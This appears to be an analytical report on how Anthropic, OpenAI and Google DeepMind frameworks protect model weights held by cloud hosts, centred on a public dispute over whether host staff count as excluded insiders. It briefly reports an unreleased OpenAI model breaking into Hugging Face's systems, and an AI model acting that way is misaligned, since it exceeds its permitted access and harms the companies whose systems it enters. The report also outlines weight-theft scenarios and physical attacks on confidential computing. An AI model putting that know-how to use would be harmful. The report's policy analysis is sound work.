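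Anthropic's policy mentions contractors in one place. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers restrict and monitor "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive, so that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not cause a catastrophe. This is a much broader view of insiders than the one in footnote 11, which excluded people because they had access. A cloud host's administrator might count as a contractor or one of the "other insiders", but Anthropic doesn't say so. The recommendation is mainly about people who get around a company's internal rules on using its models, or who modify the models without permission. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats, including concerning behaviour by insiders.

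Under the same set of recommendations, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This could matter a great deal to cloud hosts, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also developers and could all join such a regime. Anthropic would then have less reason to guard against Google deciding, as a company, to take Claude, but it would still have reason to guard against a rogue Google employee or a criminal group that broke into Google's data centre. None of this affects present duties, because it is part of a recommendation and depends on a regime that Anthropic proposes but doesn't claim exists.

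The policy still requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, but it now describes them as "e.g., deployment partnerships", where version 2.2 had "i.e.". If the change was deliberate, the review could now include contracts to rent machines for training. But the policy no longer has a partner clause, so the officer has no explicit standard for partners to compare the contracts with.

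### The Roadmap, the Risk Reports and the California framework

Anthropic now sets out many of its security plans and practices in other documents, including the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes goals for improving security and other protections. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", so a goal of inspecting every cloud host would not oblige the company to do it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned research projects on ambitious new security methods and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

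Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, have more force. They describe the protections in place for each model and how effective they are. Anthropic must then keep to that description or report significant changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If a Risk Report described equivalent controls at hosts, Anthropic could still relax them, but it would have to disclose a significant change.

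Readers may not see much of that information, because Anthropic may redact Risk Reports to protect details about organisations it works with and to comply with third-party contracts. Both reasons could easily apply to a cloud host. Anthropic must say when it has redacted something, and it aims to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. In other cases, Anthropic is only working towards outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the added transparency but notes that the Roadmap and Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

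Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic describes this as its framework for meeting legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers how the company protects its weights, so a partner clause there would have more legal force than the one in version 2.2 did. Anthropic's public summary doesn't mention partners, but it covers weight protection in only half a sentence, which is too brief to show whether the framework has such a clause.

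### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Explicitly covers models deployed in partners' environments | No mention of partners' environments |
| People | Criminals and other listed attackers; unclear on hosts' staff; excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights | No list of attackers in the company's plan; contractors named only in a recommendation |
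| Standard | Anthropic's own ASL-3 criteria, by whatever controls | Protections at least as robust as the existing ASL-3 ones; no explicit standard for partners |
| Proof | Internal Safeguards Report; public summary | Public Risk Reports with redactions; outside review required only in some cases |
| Consequence | Restrict deployment and training; delete the weights if nothing else works | Report significant changes; no duty to withdraw weights from a partner |

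Version 2.2 required nearly equivalent protection, but only against a list of attackers that left out many insiders. Birch, the invented host that could not stop criminal groups, would have failed because those groups were on the list. Anthropic would have had to improve Birch's security or restrict the model. Any Birch administrator could also copy the weights unnoticed, but that might not have counted against Birch. If its administrators were insiders, the policy would have excluded them because of their access.

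Under version 3.4, Anthropic would arguably be breaking its promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections if Birch had provided equivalent controls since 2025 and then let them lapse. If Birch were a new host, critics could argue that giving it the weights made those protections less robust, but they could no longer cite a clause that holds partners to Anthropic's own criteria.

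## The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum that many AI safety researchers read, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking version 2.2 of its own policy, which was then in force. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. Habryka had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly, as did his colleague Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewrite.

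### Habryka's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic promises to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their ordinary data centres, so the weights are there.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights, and could give the team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
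4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against attackers it has promised to stop, which would put it in breach of its policy.

Habryka inferred the second step from the long list of regions where the clouds offered Claude. This step is the best supported of the five, at least for Amazon, whose manual describes copies of providers' software in accounts that Amazon operates. For the third step, he thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or access logs that the host could not alter. Even if Anthropic had them, it would have to trust the host about where the servers were and what the cameras covered.

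The first step depends on how Anthropic's exclusions work. Habryka argued that the exclusion for about ten highly capable non-state groups doesn't cover the hosts, because a team with physical access wouldn't need to exploit undiscovered software flaws. The list would also be hard to keep to about ten if it included every organisation with as much hacking skill as Amazon or Google. Anthropic also excludes sophisticated insiders, which he took to mean people who work at Anthropic or, at most, its contractors.

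In a postscript, he guessed that the Microsoft deal had made matters worse. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than the other two companies', so less capable outsiders might also be able to steal Claude. He said he was "really not confident" of this, and the main argument doesn't depend on it.

Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised, not that it was reckless. He thought its security promises had always been unrealistically ambitious, and he wasn't sure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

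### Clinton's two answers

Clinton replied, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He added that this included cloud environments and that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He agreed that such an exception would have been a violation. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with the backing of their own senior executives. If so, he would accept that Anthropic was complying. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern, and also made some comments off the record.

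Clinton said publicly that the protections reach the hosts, but he apparently said in private that the standard doesn't cover this attacker. Both can be true, because Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 protection at Amazon and still have no defence against an Amazon executive if the standard never called for one. In that case, the public assurance doesn't answer Habryka's question.

Clinton was in a good position to know what Anthropic required of its hosts, so his statement carries some weight. Outsiders couldn't check it, though, and a later disclosure about a different safeguard is a reason for caution. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000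 people had access to those platforms. The lapse had nothing to do with theft of the weights, and Clinton may not have counted those platforms as deployment environments. But the filters were off there when he wrote, and they were one of the main protections Anthropic introduced with ASL-3.

### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky argued that the scenario was out of scope after the May 2025 change. He kept this separate from Clinton's point about the level of security at cloud partners.

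He understood "insider" to include people at other companies who have authorised access, citing a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He considered this a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work. He also thought extra defence against them was worth less, because a company already has selfish reasons to vet them and keep their number small.

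He also argued that the main danger from models at the ASL-3 level of capability was their use by individual terrorists and small groups, and that security able to keep out most opportunistic attackers would contain this threat. He thought theft by a cloud company would not add appreciably to that risk, although it might with much more capable models.

This is a good argument about what the policy should require, because Google trains its own frontier models and would hardly become more able to build a biological weapon by stealing Claude. It is a weaker argument about what version 2.2 did require. Most corporate spies want to compete with Anthropic, not build weapons, and Anthropic still listed them among the attackers to stop. If that motive didn't exempt other companies' spies, it is hard to see why it should exempt the hosts' spies.

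### How many people count as insiders

Habryka replied that he had discussed the question with about five to fifteen people, many of whom knew something about computer security, and that he was "pretty confident" Karnofsky's reading was idiosyncratic. He had also asked chatbots about the policy, including Claude, and their answers supported his reading. Neither is strong evidence, since he chose the people himself and chatbots have no special information about what Anthropic meant. He gave about a 75% chance that a neutral third party would take his side.

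He then estimated that some 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders under the broader definition, whereas he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Both figures are guesses, but the gap matters because Anthropic had justified the exclusion partly by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He thought that people inside Anthropic would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition.

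Habryka pointed out that the test in footnote 11 of the policy is access to "systems that process model weights". A data centre manager may be able to access such a system without permission to access the weights. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

After this concession, Karnofsky said he now thought of the in-scope attackers as including partners' employees "who have physical access to machines but not authorized access to weights". His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

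His last position is hard to reconcile with his first. If a technician without authorised access is in scope, he presumably stays in scope when his boss tells him to steal the weights. The theft could be out of scope only if the executive who ordered it, or someone on the team, had authorised access. Habryka found it strange to think of the heads of rival companies as having authorised access. He estimated that the exemption would still cover hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive, or perhaps only tens, since he didn't know whom Anthropic had authorised.

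The two men still disagreed at the end about whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments. Karnofsky had also said that Anthropic would treat a theft as a security incident even if the attacker was out of scope.

### Would a host try it?

Karnofsky didn't believe that the cloud companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners. He also thought executives were unlikely to agree to such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on social media, said such a theft would almost certainly be a felony that would send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. He thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team for attacking its own American customers.

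Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of one, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights this way within the next year. Neither guess was based on data.

He also sketched the conditions under which theft might be profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value (30% of 10%), so the theft would be profitable on average only if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. Habryka thought these conditions could arise within months. But the calculation leaves out the prospect of prison, which executives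 would face personally, and a theft that needs a whole team may well have more than a 10% chance of being discovered. He replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions with, in his view, much less to gain.

The hosts' motives affect how much the gap matters, but they do little to settle whether Anthropic kept its promise. Anthropic listed the types of attackers it would stop, without limiting the list to those likely to try. Habryka also noted that AI companies and their largest rivals have more use for Claude's weights than a car maker does. It would be odd for a promise about corporate espionage to exclude three of the companies most likely to steal the weights.

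### A dilemma for Anthropic

The central question in the dispute is whether a cloud host's staff count as insiders. Either answer helps Anthropic in one respect and hurts it in another.

| Who counts as an insider | Host's technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights | Host's employee with permission to access the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights (the footnote, applied to hosts) | Out of scope | Out of scope |
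| Hosts' staff only if they have authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later reading) | In scope | Out of scope |
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | In scope if part of a listed group, such as an espionage team | In scope if part of a listed group |

If everyone at a host who can reach the machines is an insider, Anthropic did not break its promise by leaving the weights open to them, because the policy required no defence against insiders with access. But the promise would then give the least protection where Anthropic has the least control, because Anthropic would not have to defend against the people at each host who are best placed to steal the weights. Habryka took this to its extreme and asked whether Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies if they promised not to use them. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic would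 still have had to protect those copies against everyone else.

Even on this reading, Anthropic couldn't ignore the hosts' internal security. As another participant in the discussion noted, criminal groups typically break in by taking over an insider's account. These groups are in scope even if the administrator whose account they use is not. Anthropic would therefore have needed controls on what a host's administrators can do, and many of these would also hinder a dishonest administrator.

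If the hosts' staff are outsiders, the promise keeps its ordinary meaning, and the question becomes the factual one of whether the hosts' machines are secure against the people who operate them. Karnofsky's later reading raises mostly the same question, because few people at the hosts are likely to have authorised access.

Anthropic could also argue that it would keep its promise even if it failed to protect the weights against all three of its cloud hosts. It promised to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts", and three companies are a small share of those that might attempt corporate espionage. The wording allows this reading, but these three companies already hold the weights, so the reading would make the promise much less useful than it looks.

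### What Amazon's Nitro System protects against

The best public evidence that a host can lock out its own staff concerns Amazon. AWS divides its machines among customers using chips and software called the Nitro System, and claims that none of its staff, however senior, can access customers' data, a guarantee it calls "zero operator access". One participant cited this against Habryka, arguing that he had confused standing next to a server with having access to it. In a well-run cloud, the participant wrote, even someone inside the data hall can't get around the access controls.

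NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed these claims for AWS in 2023. It found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims" and no sign that an employee could obtain such access to any host. NCC Group has a reputation to protect, so its review is useful evidence that theft by a single dishonest administrator at AWS would be difficult.

However, NCC Group only checked the system's design against AWS's claims about administrative access, which means the logins, internal tools and commands that staff use to run the machines. Such a review can't establish how well a server resists a skilled team that takes it apart. The participant used AWS to represent any competent cloud company, but the review covered only AWS, so its findings are not evidence about Google or Microsoft.

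It also isn't obvious whom Nitro keeps out when Amazon itself serves the model. Nitro separates a customer's software from the staff who run the underlying machines. In Bedrock, Amazon's own Bedrock team is in the customer's position, because it operates the accounts that hold the providers' models. Nitro should stop AWS's infrastructure staff from reading the Bedrock team's machines, but it doesn't by itself stop the Bedrock team. AWS makes separate claims about the Bedrock team's access for Mantle, its newer serving engine, which doesn't run every Claude model.

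"Zero operator access" is also a claim about what employees can do, while Habryka's scenario involves the company itself. AWS designs the chips, writes the software and approves changes to both. An engineer acting alone may be unable to access the weights, but AWS's leadership could in principle order a change to the system that keeps engineers out. Quite a few people would have to cooperate with the change or be unaware of it, which makes discovery more likely.

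### Anthropic's confidential inference paper

Habryka's main evidence from Anthropic was *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on design principles and security risks. It appeared in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. Confidential inference means running a model with confidential computing. Anthropic gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it.

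Habryka reasoned that Anthropic would not have set out what data centres need to do if its hosts were already doing it. The companies' descriptions fit this reading. Anthropic wrote that it was "researching and building" the technology, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) called the work a step "toward a future" in which developers can deploy powerful models with cryptographic guarantees. A later forecast, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, also treats the technology as mostly still to come. It gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such clouds could keep weights encrypted outside a protected environment.

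This is fairly good evidence that in mid-2025 Anthropic did not have complete technical protection against its hosts. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic breached the ASL-3 standard, because ASL-3 never required confidential inference. A company can publish a design for much stronger security while meeting a lower standard by other means. One of Habryka's critics also said it was his understanding that Claude's weights already ran in a locked-down environment that received decryption keys only when needed, but he gave no source.

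### Physical access

Confidential computing makes theft by the machine's operator much harder, but research from 2025 suggests that it doesn't reliably stop someone with physical access to the hardware. That autumn, academic teams published several physical attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used inexpensive equipment to defeat protections in widely used Intel and AMD server processors. Some of the work also undermined attestation, so that a compromised machine could pass as a sound one. The chipmakers generally treat such attacks as outside what these products are meant to prevent.

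The researchers did not test the machines that run Claude, and results for Intel and AMD processors don't necessarily apply to Amazon's Nitro hardware or Google's AI chips. The findings still support Habryka's fourth step, the claim that even a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to a typical server could recover the weights while the machine was using them. The attack may take more skill than "mildly" suggests, but the research makes it hard to argue that ordinary servers are built to withstand such a team.

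RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a better-protected alternative, in which purpose-built sites run AI models with few features, fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND believes companies could build these sites now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. A commercial service that sells Claude in many regions and updates it often is close to the opposite of such a site.

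The critic who believed that Claude ran in a locked-down environment also objected that hardware is only part of security. The critic said that hosts have guards, background checks, logs and rules requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and that Habryka had not shown these were inadequate. The critic added that the same companies run clouds for the US government's most secret data, so they know how to guard against their own staff. Habryka answered that, as far as he knew, Claude ran in their normal data centres and not only in the secret ones.

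These measures probably work well against one dishonest technician. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access get a colleague to approve it for a limited time. It applies this to hosting as well as development, and describes the practice as already widespread at major technology companies. But the host's managers control these measures. If a senior executive orders the theft, the colleague who is supposed to refuse works for that executive.

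On the evidence available, Anthropic's promise therefore probably held against a lone employee at AWS, but probably not against AWS, Google or Microsoft acting as a company. If the hosts' staff count as outsiders, Habryka is more likely right than wrong that Anthropic was in breach. Confidence either way would require private evidence, such as the contract terms or an independent test of the machines. Habryka had earlier offered 2:1 odds on what an independent expert would conclude about such a threat, but a bet settled by opinion would not have supplied that evidence.

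### After the 2026 rewrite

Habryka suggested three ways to bring the policy into line with Anthropic's practice. He thought the best was an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Failing that, Anthropic could use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the word. Karnofsky promised to push for a clarification or revision, but he had also come to doubt that the policy should contain so much detail.

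The February 2026 rewrite followed the second thought. It removed the list of attackers and the definitions of insiders, so nobody can repeat Habryka's argument against the current text. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged confusion about what ASL-3 security was for. Some people believed it was meant to stop even technically skilled Anthropic employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others believed in a lower standard that didn't cover such insiders, which he thought Anthropic probably met. He was discussing Anthropic's own employees, and his account doesn't resolve how to classify the hosts' staff.

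The current policy is closer to Karnofsky's position. For models that could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights, and it is concerned with individuals and relatively small teams. An espionage team ordered by a cloud company's executive to steal the weights would not be acting opportunistically and would be unlikely to make such weapons. Anthropic recommends security that would clearly have to deal with attackers of that strength only when models reach higher levels of capability.

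The old dispute still affects what Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections requires at cloud hosts, because that depends on what protections the hosts had before. If Clinton was right, the hosts' copies of the weights had full ASL-3 protection in 2025, and Anthropic must now maintain it. If Habryka was right, the hosts' machines were never secured against their operators, and Anthropic can keep its promise without adding that security.

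Any further evidence is most likely to come from Anthropic's Risk Reports. One Anthropic report has an appendix on model weight security that lists notable controls. The preceding appendix is fully redacted, including its title.

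## What the other developers' frameworks say

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current frameworks have no clause like the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which held partners' environments to Anthropic's own security criteria. OpenAI promises to vet its suppliers and mentions the security of "hosting infrastructure". Google DeepMind sets security levels for weights but doesn't mention hosts, suppliers or contractors. Neither company sets a standard specifically for partners, though a reader could argue that either company's duties extend to a partner's copy of the weights.

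### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's framework, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document in May, so the two need to be read together.

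The Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's safety posts from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement, so the 2025 version is probably still in force.

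OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It didn't, and the framework's detailed list of security practices is still for High models. For Critical models, the section on development calls for additional controls and an approach that is robust to malicious actors inside and outside the company, but it doesn't list the controls. Astra is on sale through Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's most dangerous model is probably on another company's machines, under the framework's least specific security requirements.

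### Vetting suppliers

The list for High models includes "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries". This is the closest the Preparedness Framework comes to a rule for partners that hold weights. A company that rents computers to OpenAI is a supplier in the ordinary sense, but the item is about the software supply chain and also calls for buying hardware and software from reputable sources. OpenAI seems to be worried that suppliers will sell it something unsafe, not that they will lose the weights it gives them. Even if the item covers hosts, it doesn't set a level of security they must reach, so OpenAI could find a host's security weak and still leave the weights there.

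The list also includes "physical and datacenter security" but doesn't specify whose data centres. Excluding rented ones would be odd, because Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models in their own data centres.

The list is probably binding, though this isn't entirely clear. OpenAI introduces it with "We will require the following practices", but it is in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that OpenAI says is not definitive. The introductory sentence should probably prevail because it is more specific.

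The rules on when OpenAI must review a model again may do more to protect a partner's copy. The framework applies to any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means the earlier safety assessment no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant features. Giving Amazon a copy to run in accounts OpenAI can't access isn't one of the examples, but it would change who could steal the weights.

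If OpenAI counted this as a significant change, it would have to write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each to security controls and other safeguards. Theft from the host should be one of those ways. The company's Safety Advisory Group would then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a much better test than whether OpenAI has vetted a supplier. But the same group also decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework applies, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members.

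### Adversaries without a list

OpenAI designs its security practices to protect against "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't define either group. Part of the dispute over Anthropic's policy was whether a technician at a cloud host was one of the insiders it excluded. That question doesn't matter under OpenAI's framework, which excludes nobody and so covers the technician as either an internal or an external adversary.

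OpenAI doesn't specify how capable an adversary its security has to stop. Its practices align with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, which are standards and assessment schemes organised around security controls rather than attackers' capabilities. OpenAI mentions FedRAMP only for its own practices, whereas the American defence clause applies it to cloud providers.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, apparently calls for OpenAI to discuss which actors it plans to be robust to and which it doesn't, as Anthropic had. Without such a list, OpenAI is harder to hold to account. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise because Anthropic had named corporate espionage teams among the actors it planned to be robust to. Nobody could make the same argument against OpenAI, even if its hosts were equally able to take the weights.

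OpenAI requires independent auditors to check its security controls regularly and promises to summarise the findings publicly. It doesn't say whether the audits cover hosts. Models rated High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those rated Critical must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. The security list doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw weights from a supplier that fails its vetting.

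OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards, any protection that partners owe indirectly could fall too, as under Anthropic's version 2.2.

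### "Hosting infrastructure"

OpenAI is more specific in the Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers risks from the "storage" of models as well as from their development and use, which suggests that it applies to copies wherever they are stored. It also states that access controls and inspections protect the "physical security of hosting infrastructure". This is the most direct reference to hosting in either company's framework, but OpenAI doesn't specify who owns the infrastructure or who inspects it. At a Microsoft data centre, Microsoft presumably runs the access controls, and the inspector could be OpenAI, Microsoft or an outside auditor.

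OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and protects access with multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs. It doesn't mention encrypting the weights while the model is running, when a host could read them. Its list of measures is "non-exhaustive", so OpenAI may use confidential computing without saying so.

These protections are for "unreleased" weights. If that means weights OpenAI hasn't published, they cover GPT-6 Astra, which customers can use but not download. If it means the weights of models OpenAI hasn't launched, they exclude every copy that a partner is using to serve customers. The broader meaning is more likely, because a launched model's weights are just as worth stealing.

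OpenAI's measures against insiders apply to "personnel (employees and contractors)", whom it screens and trains. This plainly includes OpenAI's own contractors, but probably not an Amazon technician, who works under a contract between the two companies but not for OpenAI.

Under this framework, OpenAI would have some trouble justifying the use of a host like Birch, the invented company whose administrators could copy the weights unnoticed. If the framework covers Birch's machines, unnoticed copying is hard to reconcile with continuous monitoring and detailed logs. But Birch's inability to stop criminal groups might not count against it, because OpenAI lists controls without specifying which attackers they must stop, so Birch could have every listed control and still lose the weights to a competent criminal group.

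OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it doesn't connect this rule to hosts. The newer framework also leaves out suppliers, so OpenAI's promise to vet them appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI is clearer about hosts when it addresses governments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, "inference providers" (services that host and run models), companies that offer models to end users, and users to secure the systems they control. Amazon and Microsoft would then have their own legal duty, regardless of their contracts with OpenAI. This would be an improvement, but it could also let a developer leave the security of the host's machines entirely to the host. EU law avoids this problem for banks by keeping them fully responsible.

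### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect in April and covers models developed by Google. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, based on RAND's scale:

- Level 2+ for models that substantially help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with cyberattacks, or with large-scale manipulation.
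- Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress.
- Level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition, which supplements RAND's SL2 with measures "designed to address risks from insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, but Google DeepMind promises only to address the risk from them, not to stop them. Possible measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and tests that imitate well-resourced attackers.

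This level mostly doesn't cover state attackers. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it argues that society could adapt to a theft and use AI for defence, so the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation. It also argues that the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Karnofsky makes a similar argument about Anthropic. Both arguments are weaker if a more capable thief publishes the weights.

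Google DeepMind's framework is ambiguous about whether the levels cover a copy held elsewhere. Its conditions for accepting a model's risk refer to security "applied to the model weights", and a copy in a customer's data centre contains the same weights. However, the company plans to protect weights using "Google's common security infrastructure", and it describes testing "security infrastructure at Google". The framework seems to assume that the weights stay with Google. That is reasonable for a developer that owns a cloud, but the framework therefore gives little guidance on copies held outside Google.

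It is similarly unclear whose staff are covered. "Insider threats" is not defined, and the background checks are for "personnel with sensitive access", which probably means Google's staff but could include another company's.

Even if the levels do apply to a partner's copy, Google DeepMind can accept a model that falls short of the recommended level if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Birch would fall well short of Level 2+, but Google DeepMind could leave a model there if it concluded that Birch was no less secure than competing developers' hosts. For Level 4, Google DeepMind adds that the whole field must adopt the standard.

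Outsiders would find it hard to check such a judgment. The framework commits the developer to penetration tests and other assessments, but does not require an independent auditor or publication of the results. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes Level 2+ but criticises the framework's reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

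### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are among the eleven developers whose frameworks include weight security, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. All four set conditions for halting deployment, but only Meta and Microsoft also set them for halting development. The difference matters for weight security because a thief can steal a model before its release.

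None of this shows whether the four companies' duties extend to copies that other organisations hold, so the table compares only OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic.

| Framework | Place | People | Standard | Proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Partners' environments not mentioned | No list of attackers in its own plan | At least as robust as its existing ASL-3 protections | Public Risk Reports with redactions | Report significant changes |
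| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Data centres and suppliers, with no explicit duty for hosts' copies | "External and internal adversaries", undefined | None for suppliers | Outside audits of OpenAI's controls, summarised publicly | Sufficient safeguards before deployment; no duty to withdraw weights from a supplier |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Hosting infrastructure", owner not stated | OpenAI's employees and contractors; hosts' staff not mentioned | A list of controls | Inspections by an unnamed party; outside audits | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high; nothing specific to hosts |
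| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The weights, apparently on Google's infrastructure | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at Level 2+ | Recommended levels based on RAND's | Tests of Google's infrastructure, with no duty to publish | Google may accept lower security |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each contain part of what a partner clause needs. Google DeepMind's describes the attackers, so an auditor could in principle test a host against its levels. OpenAI's mentions hosting and suppliers but sets no level for an auditor to test against. OpenAI's gap probably matters more at present than Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's models run on at least two other companies' clouds, while Google can keep its models on its own.

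### Google, Microsoft and Amazon as hosts

Anthropic's silence about partners would matter less if Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks also covered the weights those companies hold for Anthropic or OpenAI.

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't cover other developers' weights. It defines frontier models by comparison with "other Google models" and defines external deployment as release to organisations outside Google. Claude is not a Google model, so the framework doesn't cover it even when Google operates the software that serves it.

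Google DeepMind's framework mentions other developers' models only as a point of comparison. If a comparable model from another company is publicly available with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can count this as a reason that releasing its own model adds little risk. Claude could therefore affect how strongly Google protects Gemini, but the framework does not require Google to protect Claude.

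Amazon's wording is similarly limited. The passage that METR quotes requires safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a threshold, and "the development team" then applies them. If Claude could help a novice build a biological weapon but Amazon's own models couldn't, nothing in that passage would require stronger security for Claude, even though Amazon's machines hold a copy. Any such duty would most likely come from Amazon's contract with Anthropic.

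The passage METR quotes from Microsoft's framework is less clear, because it refers to testing "a model" without specifying whose. Microsoft uses the results to decide on safeguards and deployment. It could do this for a model it only hosts, but the passage doesn't clearly require it to.

Security measures that a host takes for its own models may still help protect the models it hosts for others. If Google strengthens its shared infrastructure to protect Gemini, an outside hacker will probably find it harder to steal Claude from the same data centres. The benefit is smaller against Google's own staff, because controls that stop a Google engineer from copying Gemini don't necessarily apply to the systems that hold Claude, and Google has less to lose if someone takes Claude. Anthropic also can't count on the benefit lasting, because Google could change its infrastructure without breaking any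 promise about Claude.

### State law in California and New York

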